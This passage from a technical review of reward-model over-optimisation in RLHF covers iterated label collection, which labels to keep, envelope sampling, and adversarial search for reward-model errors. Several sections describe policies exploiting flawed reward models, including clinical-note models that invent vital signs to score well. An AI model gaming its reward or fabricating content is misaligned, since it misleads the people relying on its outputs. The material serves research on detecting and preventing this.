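Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compared labels collected throughout training with labels collected only at the start. Their policies controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. Raters normally chose between two short video clips, but for this comparison a program that knew the true score made the choices. Policies did poorly when the reward model was trained only on early labels. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the reward model had learned only part of the true reward, because the situations the policy encountered changed during training.

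They collected labels quickly at first and then more slowly, halving the rate each time the elapsed training time doubled, so each doubling received the same number of labels. This gave the reward model a good start and left labels for late in training.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained large language models at Anthropic in repeated rounds. About once a week, they trained new reward models and policies, then had crowdworkers compare the new policies' responses. They had noticed that reward models became less reliable at high scores and suspected that the training data contained too few good responses.

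To test the loop, they trained two policies with the same settings and the same number of labels. One used about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other used an even mixture of responses from early models, best-of-n sampling and policies trained in the loop. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, but because its data included both best-of-n and loop responses, we can't tell how much each contributed.

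Bai and colleagues also worried that training makes a policy's responses more alike, which would leave raters with little to compare. They partly addressed this by collecting responses from several versions of the policy at once.

### Which labels to keep and where to restart

A designer who repeats the loop has to decide what to do with the old labels, reward models and policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared several options for each. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a large reward model supplied the gold labels. It had 7 billion parameters, the policy had 410 million, and the reward models trained in the loop had 70 million or 160 million.

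In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better response in each pair. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the policy for 6,000 steps with a small KL penalty. They measured the reward model's score and the gold score on 2,000 other instructions. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

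| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for fitting | newest batch; a sample from every batch; all labels | All labels did best, and the sample did slightly better than the newest batch |
| Reward for training | newest reward model; average or minimum of all the reward models' scores; one model with averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters; the average and minimum did much better at 160 million |
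| Policy at the start of a round | original; latest; a blend of the two most recent starting and finishing points | The original was the most reliable |

Over-optimisation decreased from round to round. With the first reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. With the fourth reward model, the gold score stayed positive, even when Wolf and colleagues trained that model on only the newest batch of labels. That batch was no larger than the first, so the improvement came from labelling different outputs rather than more of them.

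Training on all the labels worked better still, but by the fourth round this meant using four times as much data. Training on a sample from every batch, with the total size held constant, was barely better than training on the newest batch alone. The number of labels therefore seems to have mattered more than the mix of old and new ones.

Most methods improved little after the third round, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after the fourth. One likely reason is that a reward model with 70 million parameters can't reproduce every judgement of one with 7 billion, however many labels it gets. Good responses also become harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of comparisons from early models but only 67% of those from the loop.

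Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of scores from the gold model and the reward model. The mismatch shrank as the policy's outputs became more like those in the training data, then grew as the policy moved past them. So even a recently refitted reward model can fail if the policy trains against it for too long.

### Why an old error can persist

The exact solution to the training objective helps explain why restarting is safer. Suppose that each round's KL penalty measures distance from the policy at the start of that round. If the designer restarts from π₀ every time, the final policy depends only on π₀ and the latest reward model. If training continues from the previous policy, the rewards add up:

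πₖ(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp( β · (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) )

An error in r₁ stays in this sum even after later reward models correct it. In the three-answer example, suppose the first reward model scores the fabricated answer 2, the second scores every answer correctly, and both rounds use β = 4. A restarted policy then gives the fabricated answer 0.03% of the time, while a continued policy gives it 1.9% of the time. Under the continued policy, the fabricated and correct answers each receive a total reward of 2 over the two rounds, so the odds between them return to their starting value of 1 to 50.

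The continued policy still has the higher true reward, 0.97 compared with 0.94, because it has had two rounds to move away from the vague answer. Restarting gives up that extra progress, but it also protects against a problem the formula leaves out: a policy needs to produce some good outputs to learn from them.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores that didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth rounds. Blending the policies' weights steadily improved the average results, but the worst runs still didn't recover. Every round lasted 6,000 steps regardless of the gold score, so these results don't show what would happen if the designer stopped each round earlier.

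### Written feedback and scores

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, continued training from the latest policy and still got good results. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger Claude model, acting as the expert, wrote a detailed critique of each output and then scored it out of 100. The reward model started from the same model as the policy.

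Training directly on the expert's scores used on the order of 100,000 labels and raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton treated these gains as the maximum. Training against a reward model that had never been trained on the expert's labels achieved 8% of the maximum gain for stories and 39% for plans, even at the best checkpoint they found.

Their most successful method fine-tuned the reward model to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, then updated it at regular intervals with feedback on the policy's latest outputs.

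| Task | Initial labels | Labels per update | Training steps between updates | Share of maximum gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, Ye and Benton also trained a reward model on the scores alone, with as many labels as in the first row. Each update sharply improved its agreement with the expert on the current policy's stories. But the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps in every round, while the reward model trained on full feedback resisted over-optimisation for much longer.

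A likely explanation is that a score shows that a story is weak but not why. The weak stories in a batch may also be short or have similar endings, and a reward model can fit the scores by penalising those features. The policy can then change the ending and get a higher reward for an equally weak story. If a critique points out a contradiction in the plot, the reward model can learn to penalise contradictions in other stories too.

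Another experiment fits this explanation. Ye and Benton gave the reward model the expert's critique, had it write its own assessment, and then trained it to produce that assessment without seeing the critique. This worked as well without the expert's scores as with them. But these reward models write out their reasoning before giving a score, while the scores-only model returns a number immediately. That reasoning may account for some of the difference.

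Changing only the reward model's instructions was less effective. Ye and Benton had the expert model turn its own critiques into scoring rubrics, which achieved up to 35% of the maximum gain for stories. Later revisions added little, and for plans the rubrics did no better than the original instructions.

They also trained the story-writing policy again from the start with each round's reward model. All the reward models agreed with the expert about equally well on stories like the starting policy's, but the later ones stayed accurate for longer as training progressed. A new policy achieved the full gain with the second or third reward model but not with the first, which had trained only on the starting policy's stories. The later reward models trained on more labels in total, so their advantage may come partly from the number of labels and not only from which stories were labelled.

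These experiments ran each method only once or twice and used a language model in place of a human expert. For plans, further updates often failed to improve the reward model's agreement with the expert, so most of the benefit may have come from the initial labels.

### Estimating whether a reward model is still useful

Ye and Benton derived an estimate of how much a small training step will change the true reward. Let A(x, y) be the reward model's score for an output minus its average score for the same input. A small step changes the output's probability by roughly η · π(y|x) · A(x, y), where η is the step size. Multiplying each change by the true reward and adding them up gives

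change in true reward ≈ η · E[ r\*(x, y) · A(x, y) ]

Since A averages zero for each input, the expectation is the covariance between the two rewards among outputs for the same input. The estimate is positive if outputs that score above average also tend to have a higher true reward. Ye and Benton usually reported it as a correlation averaged over inputs, and they needed on the order of 1,000 labelled outputs to measure it cleanly.

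In the three-answer example, raising β slightly is this kind of step. The covariance is 0.053 for the starting policy, 0.026 at β = 1 and −0.043 at β = 2, and it changes sign where the true reward peaks. Using the value at β = 1 to predict the effect of going to β = 2 would give a gain of 0.026, but the true reward falls by 0.004. The estimate applies to the next small step and can't account for outputs that become common later.

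Ye and Benton found a similar bias in real training. The estimate overwhelmingly predicted gains, even while the expert's score was falling. They suggest this was partly because failures such as incoherent or overlong stories can appear suddenly. Higher correlations helped them choose between similar reward models, but a positive correlation wasn't enough to show that training could safely continue.

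### Labelling the highest-rated outputs

When labels are very expensive, the designer also has to choose which of the policy's outputs to label. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose changes to how a small language model is built and trained, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The true reward is the resulting improvement in the small model's validation loss, so each label requires training a model from scratch. They estimated that labelling every proposal in a typical run could cost more than $16 million.

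Lin and colleagues use GPT-6-sol as their reward model. It predicts the effect of each proposal from records of earlier experiments included in its prompt. They started with 100 records. After steps 16, 40 and 64 of a 96-step run, they carried out 31, 38 and 31 of the current policy's proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the prompt. This process, which they call on-policy calibration, updates the reward model's predictions without changing its weights.

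The 100 added experiments took about 1,090 GPU-hours and cost roughly $15,500 at the paper's prices. All the experiments and predictions cost $40,100, and training the policy cost another $16,100. For language models that write one token at a time, the policy's proposals reduced the loss on new tasks by an average of 17.06 thousandths of a bit per byte. GPT-6-sol's own proposals reduced it by 6.15 thousandths, using a prompt with 300 records that cost $60,000 to collect.

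Lin and colleagues then varied how they chose the second hundred experiments.

| Experiments added to the initial 100 | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Current policy's highest-rated proposals | 17.06 |
| Random records, with no updates during training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current policy | 10.84 |

Labelling random outputs from the current policy did worse than adding random records before training, so on-policy data wasn't enough by itself. But with so few labels, one misleading record may explain this result. A random proposal for OLMo-3, one of the model families, replaced part of the attention mechanism and happened to work well on its training task. The reward model then began to overrate this change, which appeared in 53% of the policy's OLMo-3 proposals on new tasks and usually did harm there. The average gain for OLMo-3 was −6.37, compared with 7.39 when Lin and colleagues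 chose the highest-rated proposals to label. OLMo-3 made up 29 of the 60 test cases, so this drop is large enough to account for the whole difference between the overall average gains of 17.06 and 10.84.

Choosing the highest-rated proposals helps, though, because it tests the overestimates that training is about to reinforce. The initial reward model predicted that one change to the optimiser would help the NanoChat family, but it did harm. Seven of the first 31 added experiments included this change, and five of them made the model worse. By step 64, the change appeared in 8% of the policy's NanoChat proposals, whereas without new records its share rose to 79%. However, a good proposal with a low predicted gain may never be tested.

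Lin and colleagues also scored the same proposals with the old and new records, which separates the effect of the records from changes in the policy. At step 96, the reward model ranked 46% of pairs correctly with the initial records, which is worse than chance, and 61% with the updated ones. This was accurate enough for the policy to keep improving.

### The cost of new labels

The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated retraining as effective but expensive and time-consuming. For *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers collected 55,000 episodes of people interacting with an agent to begin a two-round loop on one tower-building task. Some methods avoid new labels. In *URPO* (2026), for example, Lu, Wang and colleagues trained one model as both policy and judge.

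The price of a label largely determines whether the loop is affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for the same run cost $25. Each label therefore cost less than a cent, compared with about $155 for each experiment that Lin and colleagues added.

The loop can also make each label more useful. Bai and colleagues' controlled comparison and Wolf and colleagues' results with the newest batch both showed improvements without using more labels for fitting. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated the reward model and policy as raters' choices arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched a method that used 200,000 labels collected in advance. They also modelled the reward's uncertainty, chose informative comparisons and made a small positive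 adjustment to each training signal, so frequent updates may not explain the whole reduction in labels. Their prediction of a thousandfold reduction at a million labels is an extrapolation.

Labels used for monitoring also count towards the total a method needs. Ye and Benton's rubric method used about 3,000 labels for stories, most of them to check for over-optimisation and choose between rubrics. Updating the reward model with few new labels doesn't save much if the designer still needs hundreds more to find out whether the update worked.

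### Training against a changing reward

Another objection is that the policy and reward model may keep changing in response to each other without settling. Wolf and colleagues connect this to a theorem about models that affect their own future data. A reward model is stable if the designer can train a policy against it, refit it to that policy's outputs and get the same reward model back. The theorem guarantees convergence if small changes to the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's outputs, and if the fitting loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning it has a single, clearly curved minimum.

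Standard policy training generally fails the second condition. In the exact solution, raising one output's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds by 1.1 when β = 1 but by 7.4 when β = 20. A stronger KL penalty (smaller β) therefore makes the loop less sensitive but also limits how much the policy can improve in each round.

The loop may still work without this guarantee, and the gap between the reward model and the gold model narrowed in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Designers can also make changes in the reward easier to handle. Christiano and colleagues chose training methods that tolerate a changing reward and rescaled the reward model's scores to keep their mean and spread constant. For some robot tasks, they also adjusted a bonus for varied behaviour, because a policy whose behaviour had become less varied under the old reward might explore too little under the new one. Lin and colleagues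 kept the reward fixed between updates.

Alternatively, the designer can use the loop to build a reward model, then freeze it and train a new policy against it. Ye and Benton's restarted policies achieved the full gain this way. However, even a stable reward model may be wrong about outputs that its policy never produces.

### Forgetting earlier errors

A reward model fitted only to recent outputs can lose what it learned from earlier mistakes. In the three-answer example, the restarted policy gives the fabricated answer 0.03% of the time after the correction, so the next batch of 1,000 outputs would probably not contain it. A reward model fitted to that batch alone might overrate the fabricated answer again, and the policy could return to giving it.

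The speech experiments in the previous section provide some evidence for this concern, since MetricGAN+ improved when its reward model also trained on older outputs. Wolf and colleagues likewise got their best results by keeping every label. An old label is still correct if the true reward hasn't changed, even when the policy no longer produces that output. Keeping all the labels makes refitting slower, because over four rounds with equal batches, the reward model trains on ten batches in total instead of four.

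However, a reward model doesn't necessarily forget when it changes. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the later reward models agreed with the expert about as well as the first one did on outputs close to the starting policy's. A designer can check for forgetting without collecting more labels by setting aside some from each round and testing every new reward model on them.

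## Errors that samples from the starting policy miss

Retraining exposes an error only after the policy has started to exploit it, and every round requires new labels and more training. Labelling some outputs at the start, correcting the reward model once, and then optimising the policy against it requires less labelling and training. The obvious outputs to label are samples from the starting policy. Perturbing them adds little, because the altered copies stay close to what the policy already produces. This plan fails when the reward model's worst mistakes are on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces.

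### How many samples it takes to see a rare error

Suppose that the starting policy gives an overrated output with probability p. The chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bringing this down to 5% requires

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If the starting policy produces a particular output with probability 0.001, about 3,000 samples are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With 1,000 samples, the chance of missing it is still 37%. One example may not be enough to correct the reward model, and a 95% chance of collecting at least ten requires about 15,700 samples.

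Even an error this rare can become common during training. If the reward model scores the erroneous output one point above every other output, optimising with β = 8 raises its probability from 0.1% to 75%.

The designer doesn't have to label every sample, because the reward model can score all 3,000 with little compute and a badly overrated output should be among the few that score highest. In Wahi's five-output example, output e has a probability of 0.5% and the top score, so 600 samples and a single label would probably reveal the mistake. *Whether or Where?* (2026) also needs labelled outcomes to examine the highest scores in best-of-n selection. This approach requires fewer labels but just as many samples, so an output with a probability of one in ten million would still take 30 million samples to find. Training a policy against the reward model reaches such outputs much faster.

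### One round of labels before training

Dandapanthula and colleagues studied which outputs to label when there is only one round of labelling. Their protocol has three steps:

1. Choose a distribution ρ over outputs, draw n samples from it and label them with the true reward.
2. Use the labels to correct the current reward model r, which gives a recalibrated reward model r′.
3. Train the starting policy π₀ against r′ with optimisation pressure β.

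Write π[f] for the exact solution to the training objective when the reward is f. The best possible result is π[r\*], the policy trained on the true reward. The regret is how far π[r′] falls short of it, measured by the true reward minus the usual KL penalty. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ (β/2) · C · Var_ρ(r′ − r\*)

The variance is the calibration error that remains on the distribution ρ. It excludes constant errors, which don't affect training. C is the coverage factor, the largest value of π[f](y)/ρ(y) over all outputs y and all rewards f on the straight line between r′ and r\*. If one of the policies π[f] produces an output 30% of the time and ρ produces it 0.1% of the time, C is at least 300.

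The proof uses the fact that the regret equals KL(π[r′] ‖ π[r\*])/β. Moving the reward gradually from r′ to r\* turns this divergence into a weighted sum of variances of r′ − r\*, each under the policy for one intermediate reward. Each variance is at most C times the variance under ρ, by a change of measure. The weights sum to β²/2, and dividing by β gives the bound.

### The envelope distribution

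Nobody can calculate C in advance, because it depends on the unknown true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore take a set of plausible rewards, F, and find the highest probability that any policy trained on one of them would give each output:

π̄(y) = maximum of π[f](y) over all f in F

Let T be the sum of these maxima over all outputs. Dividing each maximum by T gives a probability distribution called the envelope.

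The envelope has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor. For any ρ, the worst case is the largest value of π̄(y)/ρ(y). This maximum is at least the ratio's average under ρ, which is T, so no distribution can have a worst case below T. For the envelope, the ratio is T for every output, so its worst case is exactly T. Yuri Shtarkov proved this in 1987 for data compression.

For F, they use all rewards that differ from r by a limited amount. On outputs from π[r], the difference has a standard deviation of at most M, and its highest and lowest values are at most S apart. With p = π[r](y), this gives

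π̄(y) = p / ( p + (1 − p) · exp(−β·σ) ), where σ = min( M/√(p(1 − p)), S )

The true reward doesn't appear in this formula, so the designer needs only a policy trained against the current reward model and the probabilities that policy gives to its outputs. The envelope gives the policy's rare outputs more weight than the policy does.

The three-answer example uses β = 4, M = 1 and S = 2, which allow for the reward model's actual error. The last column shows the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fabricated answer.

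| Source of labels | Correct | Vague | Fabricated | Worst-case coverage factor | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 100 | 299 |
| Policy optimised against r | 45.0% | 6.0% | 49.1% | 16.7 | 5 |
| Envelope | 33.4% | 33.2% | 33.4% | 3.0 | 8 |

Sampling from the optimised policy turns up the fabricated answer slightly sooner than sampling from the envelope does. But the envelope has the lower coverage factor, because its samples would also reveal a mistake by the reward model about the vague answer.

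This guarantee requires both the true reward and the recalibrated reward model to lie in F, so the current reward model must already be fairly close to the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues say this assumption "typically cannot be verified". They suggest setting M to roughly the root-mean-square difference between the two rewards on outputs from π[r], but measuring that difference also requires labels. The envelope minimises an upper bound on the regret rather than the regret itself. The same number of labels may also leave a larger calibration error on the envelope's varied outputs than on a narrower set.

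### Drawing samples from the envelope

The simplest method is rejection sampling. The designer draws an output y from π[r], calculates its probability p, and accepts it with probability exp(−βS) · π̄(y)/p. The accepted outputs follow the envelope exactly, and only those outputs need labels.

The sampler may accept very few outputs. In the three-answer example, the designer would keep about one output in 1,000. In one of the paper's simulations, with only five possible outputs, each accepted sample would take about 240,000 attempts. For their experiment on clinical notes, Dandapanthula and colleagues chose S so that the sampler would accept about 80% of outputs. Sampling then takes little compute, but the envelope stays close to π[r], because at that acceptance rate the two distributions can differ on at most 20% of their probability.

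Another method trains a policy with a bonus of (1/β) · log(π̄(y)/p), which is larger for outputs that π[r] rarely gives. The method recovered the envelope in small problems where the researchers could list every output. It was less reliable when trained with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and succeeded in only 270 of 486 runs at β = 6. The researchers haven't shown that it works for language models.

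### A theorem about many rare errors

Dandapanthula and colleagues compare sources of labels in a case with one good output and K bad ones. The starting policy produces a bad output with probability ε, split equally among the K. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one, but the reward model gives every bad output a positive score, γ. Labelling an output corrects the score of that output only.

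The table uses K = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Here δ is the allowed chance that the stated result doesn't happen, not the reward model's error as in earlier sections.

| Source of labels | Result, with 95% probability | Formula | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Still fails at | K/(2ε) · log( K / (8 log(1/δ)) ) | 187,000 |
| Envelope | Succeeds by | 2(K + 1) · log(K/δ) | 20,000 |
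| Any distribution | Still fails at | K/2 · log( K / (8 log(1/δ)) ) | 1,900 |

Success means labelling every bad output, while failure leaves at least 4 log(1/δ) of them, here 12, unlabelled. The harm from those 12 depends on the optimisation pressure. With γ = 1 and β = 10, they would make up at least 73% of the trained policy's outputs. After 187,000 samples from the starting policy, about 155 bad outputs would still be unlabelled on average, which would raise the share to 97%. If every bad output were corrected, only about one in two million of the trained policy's outputs would be bad.

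The theorem assumes independent samples, training that reaches the exact solution, and an ε of at most 1/2. For the starting policy's failure, it also requires K to be at least 8 log(1/δ), which is 24 here. The theorem further requires β to be at least log((1 − ε)/ε)/γ and at least log(2K)/min(2M, S). With γ = 1, M = 1 and S = 2, β must be at least 4.6.

These numbers depend most on the assumption that each label corrects only one output. A reward model trained on a few labelled examples of invented sources may learn to mark down others, so it could need far fewer than 20,000 labels. About 300 samples from the starting policy would probably include at least one bad output, and if the reward model generalised well from it, sampling from the starting policy might be enough. The theorem describes a harder case, where the errors are rare and so varied that correcting one doesn't help with the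 rest.

Dandapanthula and colleagues present this as a failure of on-policy sampling, but by "on-policy" they mean sampled from the model before optimisation. Their proof shows that the policy optimised against r gives each bad output a probability of at least 1/(2K), so about 20,000 labels on that policy's outputs would also be enough, without the envelope. The theorem supports labelling the outputs that the policy is moving towards, which is also the aim of collecting new labels during training.

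### Clinical notes with invented vital signs

In the main experiment, the policy was Qwen3-4B, a small language model that wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The reward model was the larger Qwen3-8B, instructed to score how completely each note covered nine topics. GPT-5.6 Terra rated the notes from 0 to 1, and its ratings served as the true reward in place of physicians' ratings.

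The completeness judge rewarded notes for listing vital signs, even when the doctor hadn't mentioned any numbers. In one conversation, the doctor said only that the patient's vital signs looked completely normal. The note gave a blood pressure of 120/80 and specific values for heart rate, breathing rate, temperature and oxygen saturation. The judge scored it 18 out of 18, while GPT-5.6 Terra gave it 0.5 and counted six invented values.

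Dandapanthula and colleagues labelled eight notes from either the starting policy or the envelope. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then rewrote the judge's rubric to correct its disagreements with those labels. They trained the policy on pairs of notes ranked by the new judge and repeated the whole process three times.

After 128 training updates, 19.8% of notes had at least three invented vital signs when the labels came from the starting policy and 1.0% when they came from the envelope, compared with 1.6% before training. The 95% interval for the difference between the trained policies was wide, about 5 to 41 percentage points. Average quality was 0.563 with starting-policy labels and 0.658 with envelope labels, compared with 0.651 before training. Envelope labels prevented most of the damage, but the notes were hardly better than the untrained policy's.

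The two rubrics from the first run help explain the difference. The one based on starting-policy notes warned against inventing vital signs, but it generally let a section with an unsupported claim keep one of its two points, while a note without any vital signs got zero for that section. A note could therefore still score higher by inventing vital signs than by omitting them. The rubric based on envelope notes gave zero for any invented set of numbers.

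They also tried labelling ordinary outputs from the policy optimised against the original judge. These are the results after 64 updates, with 192 notes in each row.

| Source of the eight labelled notes | Average quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Unsupported claims per note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.589 | 29 | 6.72 |
| Policy optimised against the original judge | 0.680 | 1 | 3.56 |
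| Envelope | 0.666 | 4 | 4.62 |

Labelling the optimised policy's own notes worked at least as well as labelling the envelope's. The two sources shared 17 of their 24 labelled notes, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of the envelope's extra weighting. It does support labelling the kinds of notes that the policy moves towards during optimisation.

An earlier version with different models showed the same pattern in a single run. Without recalibration, 22.1% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs, compared with 17.4% with labels from the starting policy and 0.2% with labels from the envelope.

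### Trivia questions with a judge that rewards agreement

The second experiment used the trivia task from the first section, where optimising against the uncorrected judge at β = 4 raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. The task had 58 questions with two possible answers each, so 116 labels covered every output. Each label replaced the judge's score for one answer.

| Source of labels | Error rate after 256 samples | Samples needed to label all 116 answers |
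|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.5% | over 14,000 |
| Policy optimised against the judge | 4.8% | 1,055 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 450 |

Samples can repeat an answer that already has a label. Most samples from the starting policy were correct answers, and labelling them did not change the judge's scores for the wrong answers. With all 116 labels, the error rate was 0.06% for every source.

The results match the theorem closely, partly because the experiment satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the optimised policy exactly, and each label fixed only one answer. The clinical experiment is a better guide to ordinary training, although its measurements are less precise.

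### When errors differ in size

Labelling outputs from the optimised policy can miss smaller errors when some errors are much larger than others. In one simulation, four bad outputs had a total starting probability of 1%. The reward model scored them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5, although the true reward for each was −1. It correctly scored the good outputs 0. At β = 2, the optimised policy gave the first bad output about 400 times as often as the second, so labelling its outputs corrected only the first error. After 64 labels, regret was still above 3.4, compared with 4.0 without correction. With envelope labels, it fell below 0.2.

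This comparison allows only one round of labels. If the designer corrected the first error and trained again from the starting policy, the new policy would give the second bad output about 96% of the time, and the next batch of labels would reveal that error. Four rounds would probably be enough to find all four errors. Dandapanthula and colleagues didn't test repeated rounds, so the envelope's advantage here may be that it needs fewer rounds.

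Optimisation also moves the policy away from good outputs that the reward model underrates, so later samples may never reveal those mistakes. Labelling some samples from the starting policy as well would help, because that policy still produces the underrated outputs.

### Steering a response towards a high score

Another way to find outputs that the reward model overrates is to use its scores to guide generation. REFORM, the method in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025), first trains a policy on reversed preferences so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step, REFORM takes this policy's five most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and chooses one that raises the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. This should produce a bad response with a high score. To find good responses with low scores, REFORM uses a normally trained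 policy and chooses tokens that lower the score.

REFORM keeps a bad response only if it scores above the response people preferred for the same prompt, and a good response only if it scores below the one they rejected. Pathmanathan and Huang ran this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. For one dataset, the new examples increased the number of pairs from 42,537 to 46,790.

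Retraining the reward model on the old and new pairs together generally made it less sensitive to padding, repetition and misspellings, but not to capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell slightly, from 68.8% to 67.0% on one dataset. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on only the new pairs reduced accuracy to 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

Random edits, like edits aimed at particular features of a response, found overrated bad responses about as well as REFORM did. They failed mainly on underrated good responses. Overestimates cause most over-optimisation, so these results give little reason to expect REFORM to prevent it better than random edits would. REFORM's practical advantage is that it searches for a particular reward model's mistakes without calling a larger language model.

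REFORM can miss errors because it considers only five tokens at each step. When it considered ten or more, it found more overrated responses, but the text was less readable. REFORM also assumes that a response is bad because the reversed policy wrote it, which would add wrong labels to the training data whenever the response was actually good. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people check the examples. Policies trained with the new reward model were somewhat less harmful, but the experiments didn't follow the true reward over a long training run, which would test over-optimisation more directly.

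### A game between the reward model and the policy

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe the search for errors as a game. One player chooses a reward model, and the other chooses the policy that the reward model misjudges most:

minimise over r the maximum over π of | E_π[r\*] − E_π[r] |

In the three-answer example, the second player would choose a policy that always gives the fabricated answer, which the reward model overrates by 2. A reward model that does well in this game can't be badly wrong about any policy the second player is allowed to choose.

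Their main results are about learned simulators, which predict what will happen after each action. They prove that the gap between a policy's real and simulated performance is at most a constant times the simulator's total prediction error along the policy's path. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore search for the most damaging policy by using that error as the reward.

In five control tasks, collecting data where the simulator was wrong reduced its error in difficult regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum task, average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the simulator became less accurate elsewhere. The standard simulator used for comparison learned only from the initial, biased data, so the new data may account for much of the improvement.

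Dann and colleagues argue that the same approach applies to RLHF but ran no experiments on reward models. The opponent would need to maximise |r\* − r|, which nobody can calculate without labels, so they propose using the repeated labelling loop from the previous section, with a policy that maximises r as the opponent. This loop searches for overrated outputs but avoids underrated ones, so it covers only part of the game.

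The worst case also depends on which policies the opponent can choose. If it can choose any policy, it can put all its probability on the output that is rarest in the training data. The worst-case ratio between the policy's probabilities and the data's is then at least the number of possible outputs, which is enormous for text. The envelope includes only policies that could result from training on a plausible reward, so its coverage factor is at most exp(βS).

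### Errors among the highest scores

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show mathematically why errors at high scores matter most. Suppose that the true quality of the starting policy's outputs is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reward model's scores have the same spread but may be in the wrong order. Let q(u) be the true quality of outputs with score u. After optimisation,

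average true quality = ∫ q(u) · exp(βu) du / ∫ exp(βu) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The KL divergence from the starting policy is the same whatever the order, so the formula isolates the effect of the ranking errors.

With β = 10, a perfect ranking gives an average quality of 0.900. Reversing the order of the worst half of outputs lowers it only to 0.898, but reversing the best half lowers it to 0.595. However, the theorem assumes that outputs of equal quality get equal scores, so it does not cover a reward model that overrates bad answers only when they cite an invented source.

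Excellent outputs are rare in samples from the starting policy, so Zhang and colleagues collected responses from stronger models. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric, compared the two responses that scored highest under it, and added criteria to distinguish them. It then repeated the comparison with the new rubric. In one medical example, two good responses had tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

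They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with these rubrics and compared its responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the model. On medical prompts, the policy won 21.7% of comparisons when trained with the initial rubrics and 34.4% when trained with rubrics refined over four rounds using varied, high-quality responses. Its score on HealthBench rose from 0.300 to 0.351. The refined rubrics also ranked 47.9% of pairs of strong responses correctly, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as wrong. In longer training runs with the refined rubrics, over-optimisation started much later but still occurred.

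Responses from stronger models were less useful for fitting an ordinary reward model. Adding 5,000 of them to 5,000 responses from the policy didn't make a Bradley–Terry reward model any better for training. Zhang and colleagues argue that such a model can learn superficial features of the stronger models' writing, whereas a rubric limits the reward to stated criteria.

Good responses from other models can help a reward model distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones, while small changes to the policy's current answers may not. But they include few of the bad answers that the policy might learn to give to exploit the reward model. A rubric refined using these responses would penalise an invented source only if one of its criteria happened to cover it. To find that kind of error, the designer still needs labels on high-scoring outputs from a policy trained against the reward model.

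## Reducing the mismatch without new labels

New labels can be slow or expensive to collect, so researchers have also tried to make better use of the labels they already have. Some methods adapt the reward model to the current policy. Others leave the reward model unchanged and discourage the policy from producing outputs whose scores are unreliable.

### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, refit the reward model to the original comparisons, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to produce. If π₀ is the starting policy that wrote the responses and π is the current policy, each comparison gets the weight

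w = π(y⁺|x) · π(y⁻|x) / ( π₀(y⁺|x) · π₀(y⁻|x) )

The probability of the rater's choice cancels out of this ratio because it doesn't depend on which policy wrote the responses. On average, the weighted loss on old comparisons equals the ordinary loss on new comparisons of π's outputs. The designer needs the starting policy's probability for every response, so comparisons from unknown models can't be used.

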